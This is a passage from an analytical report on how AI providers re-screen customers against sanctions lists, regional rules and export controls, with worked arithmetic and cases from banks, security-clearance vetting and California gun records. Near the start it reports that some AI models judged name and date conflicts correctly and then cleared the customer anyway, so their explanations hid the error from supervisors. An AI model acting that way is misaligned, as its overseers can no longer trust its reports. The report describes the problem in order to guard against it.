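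The models also failed for different reasons. DeepSeek's model counted small date discrepancies as conflicts, although its instructions ruled this out. Google's treated reordered or mistyped names as different. Alibaba's often assessed the name and date correctly and then cleared the customer anyway, so a supervisor who read only its explanation would have seen nothing wrong. Huyut sensibly recommends that ordinary software compare the dates, that the model judge only names, and that people check a sample of the customers it clears. Checking only the alerts the model escalates would never reveal a listed person it had let through.

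If the hypothetical provider screened every account nightly without recording its analysts' decisions, the same 10,000 false matches would come back each morning and, at three minutes each, take 500 hours to clear again. The provider can avoid this by storing each decision with the account and list entry it concerns, and suppressing the alert until one of those records changes. If the customer changes their name, or the Treasury adds an alias or a date of birth to the entry, the alert should return. OpenSanctions keeps a log of this kind, and its analysts can revisit a judgement when new evidence arrives.

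When an analyst finds that a customer is not the listed person who shares his name, the provider should clear only that match rather than mark the customer as safe. He could be sanctioned himself the following year, and a general exemption would prevent screening from matching him to the new entry.

Remembering decisions also makes frequent screening practical. If the list in the example had 10,000 people, the 10,000 false matches would average one per listed person. On a day when the government added 50 names, the provider could expect about 50 new false matches, plus a few from new accounts. Common names would produce many more false matches than rare ones, so the number would be much higher on some days.

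### The data a provider holds

A date of birth on a sanctions list is useful only if the provider has one to compare it with. The lists can also lack detail. The typical record Smith and colleagues studied had five fields filled in, and only 14% of records included an alias. A provider may hold even less information about its users. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* gives name, email address and phone number as the identity data that users supply when they open an account. A subscriber's payment card may add a billing name and address, but a free user provides neither. With only a name, email address and phone number, the hypothetical provider would remain near the 1.9% result.

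Users can also enter any name. If half of the 200 listed people had signed up under false names, a check that finds 95% of those using their real names would find 95 people. There would still be 10,000 false matches, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct.

A provider could collect identity documents from everybody, but that is expensive and intrusive. It could instead ask only the people flagged by the name match. That would mean about 10,190 requests rather than 10 million, and the provider could settle most of them with a date of birth. But nearly all the people asked for a passport would be innocent, and many would be asked because their name is common in a country whose citizens often appear on sanctions lists.

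### Anthropic's identity checks

Anthropic's ID and selfie checks began in April 2026, and the Free Press Journal described them as a first for a major consumer chatbot. Anthropic has published only broad triggers for the checks, the broadest being "other safety and compliance measures". It accepts an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, but not photocopies, digital IDs or student cards.

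Persona, the contractor that runs the checks, holds the images, but Anthropic decides how Persona may use the data and how long to keep it. Anthropic's staff can open a record through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but the company says it does not copy or store the images or train its models on them.

Anthropic revised its privacy policy in June, effective 8 July. The new text, quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, covers the image of a user's identity document, the ID number and date of birth on it, the user's photograph or video, and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements of the face that some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. The policy applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to business subscriptions, according to Techzine. For users who have gone through an identity check, Anthropic can therefore obtain the identifiers that best distinguish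 people with the same name, but it probably cannot do so for other users.

In April, Anthropic said that the checks would help it prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that in June a spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said the new policy concerned a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal where they might otherwise have been suspended. The two explanations are compatible, but a user who sends in a passport to keep an account may not expect the company to use it as evidence for closing one.

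The announcement came shortly after the June order on foreign nationals, which covered the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so many people connected the two. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Anthropic's Claude Code product, said the change was unrelated. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* also described the change as unlikely to bring Fable 5 back. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which often do not show citizenship, so the checks as designed would not have reliably identified foreign nationals.

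Critics have concentrated on privacy. In April some users called the checks a "dealbreaker" and said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Vineet Kumar, founder of the CyberPeace Foundation, told NDTV that collecting IDs and biometric data concentrates sensitive information in one place, and asked whether the collection was necessary and proportionate and what redress users would have. Others objected to Persona's data retention and to investor Peter Thiel's stakes in both Persona and Anthropic. Kumar's question about necessity is the hardest for Anthropic to answer while it does not explain what triggers a check, because outsiders cannot judge whether asking for a passport is reasonable without knowing what suspicion it is supposed to resolve.

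### The October 2026 passport complaints

In October 2026 users began to report that Anthropic had closed their accounts immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from Reddit, X and Telegram. One came from a Russian citizen who used Claude for work and lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, which is on Anthropic's list of supported countries. He said that Anthropic had charged him for another month two days before it closed his account without explanation.

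Russians in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. One published a letter, apparently from Anthropic, which said that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. The letter did not specify the violations. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) cautions that nobody has independently confirmed that the letter is authentic or that nationality alone caused the closures.

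The timing suggests that the passport was the cause, but many of these users may already have been under suspicion when they uploaded it. The Russian news site The Insider reports that Anthropic sends verification requests when it sees suspicious activity, and sometimes at random. Many people in Russia reach Claude through virtual private networks and pay through intermediaries, both of which look suspicious. Yuri Brisov, a lawyer quoted in Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль*, sees no programme aimed at Russians and considers them indirect victims of a wider campaign against these practices.

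A user might also be banned because of where they opened their account. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed "account creation from an unsupported location" as one reason for a ban after verification, but the newer version does not. A Russian who opened an account in Moscow and then emigrated would fit that description while being eligible today. No report establishes that this happened to the subscriber in New Zealand.

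Other cases make it unlikely that Anthropic automatically bans users who show Russian documents. Kommersant found users who had passed the check and kept their accounts, and UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentions people who passed with Russian driving licences. mosregtoday.ru's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* relays the case of a user who lost his account straight after showing a Russian passport, appealed, and got it back about three hours later. He was using Claude from inside Russia through a virtual private network. If his story is accurate, Anthropic restored access to someone its own rules exclude, while the subscriber in New Zealand, who seems to have been eligible, reported losing his account.

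Holders of Chinese passports have had mixed results too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes one user who passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November. Others passed and kept using Claude.

A passport could also count as one signal among many. Meduza reports that the closures affected Russians who lived abroad without a foreign residence permit, as one would expect if Anthropic were treating a passport as evidence of where someone lives. That inference would often be correct, because most Russian citizens live in Russia, but it would be wrong for emigrants.

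This could happen even with an accurate system, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Ineligible users are much more common under a regional rule than under a sanctions list. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) calculates that customers whom Anthropic later found to be breaking its rules brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Share of revenue is not share of accounts, but suppose 5% of the 10 million accounts were ineligible. A check that found 95% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce 475,000 true matches and 9,500 false ones. About 98% of its alerts would be right, and Anthropic could fairly call it accurate, but it would still close the accounts of 9,500 people who had broken no rule. If the errors came from treating passports as proof of residence, most of those people would be emigrants.

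Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its report on 29 October, and later coverage gave no explanation. Meduza confirmed on 12 November, in *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), that the list of supported countries had not changed since May, so a change to it cannot explain the closures.

The largest claim came at the end of November, when Ivan Kopylov of the Russian company MWS AI told the news agency TASS that about nine in ten active accounts of Russian users had met some restriction, from a request for documents to a complete block. He added that fewer than 5% of those asked to prove their identity had passed. UA.News' *Nearly 90% of Russian users have lost access to Claude* reports that the estimate draws on market contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying subscribers, and that Anthropic has not confirmed it. People who lose an account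 are more likely to post about it than people who keep one, so the method probably exaggerates the failure rate. The estimate is also little help in judging the New Zealand subscriber's case, because it does not separate Russians living in Russia, whom the rules exclude, from those living abroad. Settling the question would require comparing how often Russian and other passport holders lose their accounts after a check when both connect from supported countries and showed similar warning signs beforehand. Anthropic has the records to do this, but by 12 November it had not published even the total number of checks or closures.

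## How often to check: fixed reviews, event triggers and continuous screening

A provider that can match accounts to records must also decide when to run the match. This choice largely determines the exposure window, because even a perfect check has no effect until the provider runs it. The screening cycle is the interval or event that determines when a provider checks an existing customer again. It can take four basic forms, and most long-running schemes use more than one.

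### Four designs and how each fails

The simplest design is to review every customer at fixed intervals, such as every year or every five years, whether or not anything has happened. A reviewer can ask for things that no list contains, such as a current employer or an up-to-date shareholder register, and the workload is easy to plan. But a customer who becomes ineligible the day after a review keeps access until the next one, and a company that knows the date can delay a sale until just after it. Intervals also tend to get longer. According to Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a 2017 US government guide set the interval between security clearance reviews at ten years for Secret and six for Top Secret, and recorded both figures as extensions that officials had allowed because of a backlog.

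Event-driven review is triggered by a signal, such as a payment card from a new country, a change of company name or a court notice. Its cost rises with the number of changes instead of the number of customers, and the review comes soon after the change. But a provider can respond only to events it learns about. It sees a new billing address but not a resignation, and it can't distinguish a customer whose status is unchanged from one whose change went unreported.

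Continuous screening checks all customers again whenever a list changes. The software only has to compare new names with all accounts, and new or edited accounts with the full list, unless the provider changes its own matching rules. Continuous screening works well for sanctions but badly for facts that are on no list. For example, it would never have flagged the ByteDance engineers with personal Claude subscriptions. It can also fail unnoticed, because if the list doesn't download, the software finds no matches, which looks the same as a clean result. A provider can guard against this by keeping a dummy account under a listed name and investigating whenever the software does not flag it.

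A provider can also require customers to report changes themselves. The customer usually knows first, so the report could arrive before any public record exists. But the people with the most to lose have the least reason to report. US contractors with security clearances, for example, must report problems such as arrests and risk their careers if they do not. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Process* reports that during fiscal year 2021 automated checks produced alerts about 14,000 of these contractors, 8,000 of whom had not reported the issue beforehand. Most of the alerts concerned criminal conduct or finances. A reporting duty still has some use when people often ignore it, because a provider can withdraw access for the failure to report without having to prove misuse.

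### The average exposure window

If changes in customers' status come evenly through the year, the sources of delay add up:

average exposure window = delay in the record + half the interval between checks + review time + time to cut off

On average, a customer's loss of eligibility goes undetected for half the interval between checks, because it is equally likely to happen on any day in that interval. The delay ranges from a day, if the change happens the day before a check, to almost the whole interval if it happens the day after.

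Suppose a provider relies on records that show a change 30 days late, as a company registry might. Its staff need 3 days to review a match, and access ends immediately afterwards. With yearly checks, a user keeps access for an average of 30 + 182.5 + 3 days after the change, or about 215 days. With monthly checks the average is 30 + 15 + 3, or 48 days, and with daily checks it is 33.5 days.

Multiplying the window by the number of customers who become ineligible each day gives the number of ineligible customers who have access at any moment. If 2,000 customers become ineligible each year, the daily number is about 5.5. The table shows the result for this provider and for one whose records update immediately.

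| Screening cycle | Window, record 30 days late | Ineligible users with access | Window, record immediate | Ineligible users with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 215.5 days | about 1,180 | 185.5 days | about 1,020 |
| Monthly | 48 days | 263 | 18 days | 99 |
| Weekly | 36.5 days | 200 | 6.5 days | 36 |
| Daily | 33.5 days | 184 | 3.5 days | 19 |

When records are slow to update, moving from yearly to monthly checks cuts the time ineligible users keep access by more than three quarters. Moving from monthly to daily checks achieves much less, because the record's own delay accounts for 30 of the 33.5 days that remain. Sanctions lists have no such delay, since a user becomes ineligible by being listed. Moving from monthly to daily checks against these lists cuts the number of ineligible users from 99 to 19. Providers therefore have good reason to screen against sanctions lists every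 night, but little reason to query a slow company registry that often.

To shorten the window further for slow records, the provider needs someone to tell it sooner. Suppose its contracts require employers to report departures within a day. For changes that employers do report, the window is about four days, one for the notice and three for the review. Among the contractors in the ClearanceJobs figures, about 43% of those with an alert had reported the issue. If 43% of changes reached the provider by notice and monthly checks caught the rest, the average would be:

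0.43 × 4 + 0.57 × 48 ≈ 29 days

This arrangement does better on average than daily screening alone, even though most customers ignore the duty to report. The average makes it look better than it is, since the customers who report are probably the ones who least need watching.

Changes in users' status do not always come evenly over time. When a provider or government changes a rule, many customers become ineligible on the same day, so a sensible provider runs a check that day. Anthropic may have done so on 12 November 2026, when its new regional policy took effect. A Claude user who had recently passed an identity check lost their account after a second review that day, though this single case could be a coincidence.

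The assumption also fails when customers know the schedule. If they all sell their companies just after the yearly review, the average wait until the next check approaches a full year. Unpredictable dates prevent this timing but can lengthen the average wait. When the checks on an account come entirely at random and average one a year, the average wait is twelve months instead of six, because more changes fall in the long gaps between checks than in the short ones.

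### What OpenAI requires of vetted users

OpenAI relies mainly on customers' reports and on events it can see in its own systems to learn of status changes in its trusted-access programmes for biology and cyber security.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the organisation that applies to tell OpenAI about material changes to the information on its application form. The next sentence of the terms is stricter. It makes failing to report a change of any kind in writing a material breach, so a cautious university would report every change. The person who signs also promises to report changes in writing "immediately". Separately, the customer must report suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse and violations of the terms within 24 hours.

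Under the same terms, OpenAI asks the organisation to vouch for its own controls over staff, such as periodic access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. The organisation also has to name someone to oversee access. This leaves much of the re-screening of individuals to the employer. OpenAI may ask for more documents at any time during the access period and suspend access if it sees fit, but it has not set a date by which it must re-check an organisation.

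OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, has added a condition that the company can check by computer. Individual members must switch on a setting called Advanced Account Security and sign in with a hardware key, a small physical device that holds a credential nobody can copy from it. The deadline has moved since Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models* gave 1 June 2026 for the security setting. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* later reported that members would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September to keep their access. OpenAI's help page for the programme gives existing individual members until 1 October.

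A member who turns the setting off, or no longer has a qualifying key on the account, can lose approval. To regain it, the member must fix the setup, verify their identity again and go through another review, with no guarantee of approval. This is a fairly good event trigger because OpenAI keeps the record itself and sees changes without delay, but it detects only a narrow kind of change. The key makes it much harder for a thief to take over a vetted account by phishing, and somewhat harder for the member to share it. The trigger does not detect when a penetration tester leaves the security firm whose work justified the access.

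Neither the biology terms nor OpenAI's help pages for the cyber programme give an expiry date or a schedule for checking members again. New models partly make up for this, because approving a customer for one is a chance to review it again. OpenAI will remove the older GPT-5.5-Cyber model from its API on 1 February 2027, and GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval even for organisations already in the highest tier. But these approvals are an unreliable substitute for an expiry date, because every organisation in that tier is already eligible for the intermediate model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, and can move to it without a new review.

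A repeat check applies current rules and software, so customers can fail it even if nothing about them has changed. An episode in August 2026 showed this risk. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, contains a member's account of losing access without warning after more than a month. Support staff blamed a technical fault and told the member to reapply, but the new check found the account ineligible. Other users described similar trouble. OpenAI's help page apologises for what is probably the same fault and says it will judge those affected under "current eligibility requirements". Yearly re-verification would produce some of these cases every year, and the provider's staff would need to find out whether each failed check reflected a new fact about the customer or an old error.

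### Banks and pathogen laboratories

Banks commonly do a full review of high-risk customers every year, medium-risk customers every two or three years and the rest every five years. They screen names against sanctions lists separately, usually every night. From July 2027, a European Union regulation will cap the time between reviews at one year for high-risk customers and five years for everyone else. US rules set no fixed schedule, but banks are expected to update a customer's details when their monitoring turns up a relevant change.

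Sorting customers by risk lets a provider find ineligible high-risk customers sooner with the same staff. Suppose a provider has 100,000 business customers, 5,000 of them high-risk, and enough staff for 24,000 reviews a year. If it reviewed everyone equally often, each customer would be reviewed about every four years, and one that became ineligible would go unnoticed for about two years on average. With the same number of reviews, it could check the 5,000 yearly and the other 95,000 every five years. The average delay would then fall to six months for the high-risk group and rise to two and a half years for the others. The method depends on accurate ratings, and a customer rated low-risk on old information will keep that rating for a long time.

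Before anyone may have access to dangerous pathogens and toxins in a US laboratory, the FBI runs an electronic records check called a security risk assessment. The resulting approval lasts at most three years, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. The laboratory's responsible official receives reminders 180, 90, 60 and 45 days before it expires, and the researcher sends the FBI a new form, normally without new fingerprints.

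Because approvals have an expiry date, they lapse if a laboratory misses a renewal, whereas a bank's customer keeps the account if a reviewer misses a scheduled review. Expiry is slow to catch changes, however, because the average wait for the next renewal is 18 months when approvals last three years. The programme therefore adds two event triggers. Institutions must report departures, and the government can cancel an approval at any time on new information.

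At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval from the Federal Select Agent Program. The program granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals and second approvals for people who work at more than one site. The FBI identified only 18 people whom the law bars. The yearly figure has been between 10 and 30 since 2015. Seven of the 18 were in the US unlawfully, and six had been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded.

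The 18 people barred amount to about one for every 230 approvals. The rate may be low because few people in these laboratories become ineligible, or because institutions do not put forward people who would fail. The figures combine new applicants with renewals, so we cannot tell from them how many of the 18 already had access when they failed the check, which is what a provider deciding whether to re-screen would most want to know.

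An AI company could copy the design with modest effort. If a trusted-access programme had 10,000 members and approvals lasted a year, the company would process about 40 renewals each working day, and software could handle many of them. Members who did not apply to renew would return to ordinary access.

### Continuous vetting of clearance holders

The US government has moved furthest from fixed reviews to continuous ones, in its checks of security clearances. Under the old system, as the Department of War described it in 2021, investigators re-examined people with a Secret clearance every ten years and those with a Top Secret clearance every five. On that schedule, a new problem with a Secret holder would arise, on average, five years before the next review.

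Continuous vetting replaces most of those reviews with automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, which alert a security officer. Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) reports that in one case the system found an arrest warrant for attempted murder and assault five and a half years before the employee's next scheduled review. Three days after enrolling another person, it flagged them as under investigation for ties to a terrorist organisation, when their next review might have been eight years away. The agency's director picked these examples for reporters, so they don't show the average delay, but delays this long are about what one would expect with ten years between reviews.

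For arrests, the system uses an FBI service called Rap Back, short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back. The FBI keeps a person's fingerprints, compares them with new ones entering its database and notifies the agency in real time when the person's criminal record changes. In February, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most US background investigations, began extending the service from a pilot to contractors generally (DCSA, 2026). Rap Back removes the interval between checks and leaves little delay in the record. It also avoids the namesake problem, because two people called Khalid Mehmood have different fingerprints.

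Fixed reviews have almost disappeared as a result. The Performance Accountability Council oversees the reform, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that agencies requested 7,716 periodic reinvestigations in the first quarter of 2025 and 100 in the same quarter of 2026. About 74% of the vetted workforce was in continuous vetting by then, and the council does not expect to cover everyone until September 2028. In May, DCSA (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations for contractors but kept part of the old cycle by telling them to submit an updated questionnaire every five years, presumably because some facts are not in any database that a computer can check.

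Under the new system, the delay comes from waiting for alerts to be reviewed rather than from the interval between checks. Jones, citing the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reports about 30,000 alerts a quarter in fiscal year 2023 and more than 100,000 by the spring of 2025. Volume later fell to around half that peak, by Jones's reading of official charts. Even so, the number of alerts waiting for an investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the spring quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). DCSA's total stock of cases grew from about 100,000 to 152,000 over the same period. The alerts account for roughly a third of that growth, and new requests from the military and other agencies account for much of the rest.

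The Department of Homeland Security has had similar trouble, taking an average of 13 days to review each of more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). In the hypothetical example, lengthening the review from 3 days to 13 would extend the window under daily checks from 33.5 days to 43.5. A provider that checked weekly but reviewed alerts in 3 days would have a shorter window of 36.5 days. A company with a fixed budget may gain more from another reviewer than from more frequent screening.

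The department classed 92% of those alerts as low-risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high. The high-risk group still amounts to 10,000 of the 500,000 alerts, but a reviewer who handled those first would reach them well before the 13-day average. An AI provider could also rank its alerts by how certain the match is and what the account can do, so that reviewers see an alert about a member of a cyber programme before one about a free chatbot user.

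Slow reviews also harm innocent people. LaToya Coleman, who runs security at the defence contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving into new jobs. DCSA told the same committee that it has had trouble reaching some of the people its alerts concern.

Jones calculates that continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new alerts needing review per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. At that rate, a trusted-access programme with 10,000 members would get about 113 a quarter, which one employee could handle. The programme would probably get fewer, because clearance vetting examines debts and other matters that an AI company should not examine. Connecting the records is the expensive part. Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, told Congress that the Defense Department had expected its new vetting computer system in 2019 and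 now aims to finish it in fiscal year 2027. The department has already spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones it will replace, and projects spending another $2.2 billion.

### California's armed and prohibited persons

Since 2006, California has automatically compared its records of gun buyers with records of convictions, restraining orders, mental health decisions and other events that make it illegal to own a gun. Anyone who bought a gun lawfully, was later barred from owning one and has not given it up goes onto the Armed and Prohibited Persons System. Like re-screening, the match finds people who passed the check at the point of sale but would fail it today. A small staff handles the work that follows.

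California added 12,035 people to its list of armed and prohibited persons in 2025 and removed 10,746, according to the California Department of Justice's *Armed and Prohibited Persons System Report 2025* (2026). Enforcement accounted for 4,461 of the removals, a record. Many of the others left because their prohibition expired or they died. Between 42 and 44 special agents did the fieldwork, so there were about 280 additions per agent. On 1 January 2026 the list held 27,199 people, not counting those in prison. An earlier count in CalMatters' *Outgunned* was 24,000, more than double the number in 2008.

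Dividing the number of people on the list by the number who join each year gives a rough average stay of about two and a quarter years. People under restraining orders made up 62% of those who joined in 2025 but only 18% of those on the list at the end of that year, which implies that they stay for around eight months. The same calculation gives nearly five years for everyone else. These estimates are crude, because some people are barred on several grounds and the list is still growing, but they suggest that many people keep their guns for years after the state has identified them.

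California itself cannot measure this delay properly. Under state law, a case is part of the backlog if the department has not begun investigating it within six months of its joining the list, or has not finished within six months of starting. The department told legislators that it could not produce that figure from its databases, and it is still analysing how to replace them. An AI provider could avoid this problem by storing four dates for every case from the start: when the customer's status changed, when the change appeared in the record, when the software raised the alert and when access ended. It could then calculate its exposure window instead of estimating it.

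Some of California's difficulty doesn't apply to AI providers, which can close an account without finding anybody. California's agents must find the person and recover the gun, and investigators have run out of leads on 16,306 of the people on the list, including 4,429 who have moved out of state. But providers do share the problem of incomplete records. The state knows only about recorded purchases, so it misses home-made guns and most rifles and shotguns bought before 2014, much as a provider misses a second account that a customer opened under another name.

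The department argues that the best time to remove a gun is when the person becomes barred from having it, for example when a police officer serves a restraining order and can take the weapon on the spot. It does not think more agents would be the best remedy. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is for an employer to remove a departing researcher's access on the last day of work, along with the building pass, before any record has to reach the provider.

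## Laws and orders that oblige a provider to cut off a customer

In California, the law determines whether someone may keep a gun after a conviction or restraining order, and state agents control only how soon they enforce it. AI providers usually have more freedom, because most of their exclusions come from their own terms of service, which they can change or waive for a good customer. A legal requirement to revoke access takes that freedom away.

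US law can compel a provider to cut off a customer in three ways. Sanctions prohibit almost all dealings with a person or company from the moment the Treasury lists them. Export controls prohibit particular supplies unless the Commerce Department grants a licence. The government can also send an order to a single company, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Several other measures have only been proposed.

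| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Time allowed for existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury sanctions | In force | None, unless the Treasury issues a licence |
| Export licences for companies on the Entity List | In force | Usually none |
| Affiliates Rule, covering companies that listed parties half-own | Suspended through 10 January 2027 | Up to 60 days for some transactions when it first took effect |
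| Rule on remote access to advanced chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | 90 days to obtain a licence |
| Order to Anthropic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | None |
| Customer identification rule for cloud providers | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never finalised | No effect yet |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January 2026 but not by the Senate | No effect yet |
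| Four export-control bills from Senators Husted and Warner | Introduced in August 2026 | No effect yet |

The rule on remote access is an interim final rule, so it binds companies from the day it takes effect, even though the agency is still collecting comments and may amend it.

### Sanctions

A Treasury listing freezes property as well as ending services, so it affects any money that a provider holds for a customer. If a newly sanctioned customer has $400 of prepaid API credit, the provider can neither refund the credit nor let the customer spend it. It has to hold the $400 in a blocked account and report it to the Treasury.

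Civil liability for breaking sanctions does not depend on fault, so a provider that serves a listed customer has broken the law even if it never checked the list. Criminal charges require a wilful violation, and intent also affects the size of a civil penalty. Under the main sanctions statute, the maximum civil penalty in 2025 was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

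The Treasury prohibits dealings with listed customers but leaves each company to decide how often to screen for them. In the earlier example, a provider that screened every night and took three days to review a match served a listed customer for an average of 3.5 days, although the law allows none. The provider could shorten this by suspending the account as soon as a strong match appeared and reviewing it afterwards, but an innocent person with the same name would then lose access for three days. Short lapses probably often go unpunished, since under its enforcement guidelines the Treasury considers how much harm a violation did and whether the company had a sensible compliance programme.

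A company that screens on time can still miss a sanctioned customer for years. In February 2015 the Treasury sanctioned SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps through Apple's store. Apple promptly checked its developers against the new list, but its software failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. Apple's records also named the company's sanctioned owner as the account administrator, but Apple did not screen that field. Apple found the match about two years later, after improving its software, and in 2019 it paid the Treasury $466,912 to settle the case. Failing to screen the administrator is the easier mistake to repeat for a service whose accounts have several named users.

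The Treasury can ease the effects of a listing by issuing a licence. A general licence permits a type of dealing for everyone, and a wind-down licence lasts just long enough for people to end their business in an orderly way. The International Criminal Court received 180 days and a temporary exemption for email and web hosting, whereas Judge Prost's cards stopped working at once. Cutting off a bank account without warning makes sense, because the customer could otherwise move the money. A chatbot subscription holds nothing comparable, so a week's notice would do the government very little harm. But only the Treasury can license that week, so the provider may not grant it.

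### Export licences

Under export controls, a supplier can ask the government for permission, but the government usually refuses if the customer is on the Entity List. Like sanctions, the controls apply to existing customers. In 2020 the Commerce Department put a Chinese customer of Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip-manufacturing machines, on the Entity List. Applied Materials kept supplying the customer in 2021 and 2022 without a licence, sending the machines through its Korean subsidiary for assembly. It agreed to pay about $252 million, which is the legal maximum and twice the value of the shipments, according to the *News and Updates* page (2026) of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

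The German engineering company Bosch reported itself, cooperated and received a lighter penalty. It had supplied about $72.4 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei and its listed affiliates without the required licences, and it paid $36.2 million, half the value of those sales. As a share of sales, Applied Materials paid four times as much. The cases differ in other ways, but BIS presented Bosch's as an example of the benefits of disclosure. A provider that finds an old match during re-screening therefore has a financial reason to report it as well as to close the account.

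### Whether remote use counts as an export

AI providers mostly let customers use machines remotely, whereas Applied Materials shipped machines across a border. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) describes how cloud companies worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing remote access was not an export. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity falls outside its regulations because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user.

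Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could therefore rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand becoming some of the top importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, as data centres there sold computing power into China.

BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres abroad tries to stop this by attaching the control to the chips' use. The restricted customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS measures the computing power they receive in total processing performance (TPP), which is twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, times the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is 12 million. An Nvidia H100 chip has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are enough to cross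 it:

758 × 15,832 ≈ 12,000,700

Four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 systems would also cross the threshold. The rule adds linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two sites that share resources.

The duty can also arise long after the chips are installed, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 800 H100s, about 12.7 million TPP, to a Singapore design firm. The rental needs no licence under this control. If a Shanghai company then buys the design firm, the customer's ultimate parent is in China, and on the rule's wording the operator needs permission to keep serving it, even though the chips have not moved. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient about this possibility, but the operator would detect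 such a change only by re-screening its customers' ownership.

The 90-day transition period ends on 17 February 2027. It applies only to services that predate the rule, so it would not help the operator in Malaysia if its customer were sold next summer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds the transition's scope unclear because it covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power, which the rule does not define. BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

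BIS also announced that an older control had always covered some of these rentals. Since 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says this phrase includes a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total computing power, and has advised companies in breach to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A company that thought the phrase covered only the buyer of the chips has therefore learned three years later that its customer may have been off limits. Nvidia similarly will not sell to customers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

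It is unclear whether BIS had the power to do all this. It had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it authority over remote access, and WilmerHale points out that the agency then issued the rule without the bill. A court could strike down part of the rule, but until one does, an operator that ignores the rule risks penalties on the scale of Applied Materials'.

For companies that sell access to a model, whether the November rule applies depends largely on where the servers are. It also covers a data centre abroad that rents chips to an intermediary from an unrestricted country if the intermediary uses them to provide AI models to a Chinese company. If a French developer ran its model on rented chips in Malaysia for a client in Beijing, that computing power would count towards the threshold. The rule would not apply if the developer served the same client from Virginia, because chips in an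 American data centre have not been exported.

The rule also formally removed a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models. The Biden administration had created the requirement in January 2025, and the Trump administration had announced it would not enforce it. As a result, the general regulations control access to a model mostly through the chips it runs on.

A government can also write the duty into a licence. Since January 2026, Commerce has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips going to China case by case. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, is that the recipient must use rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company that wants the chips has to screen its own users on the US government's behalf, and Commerce would struggle to check how well it does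 so.

### Proposals that do not yet bind anyone

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a more direct rule for US companies that rent out computing infrastructure, based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021 about foreign hackers' use of American servers. Each provider and its foreign resellers would have to run a written customer identification programme. The programme would record foreign customers' names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and network addresses, and verify the identities of the customers and their beneficial owners. Every year the provider would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed its programme and kept it up to date. The certification would cover the provider's procedures, not whether any particular customer still qualified.

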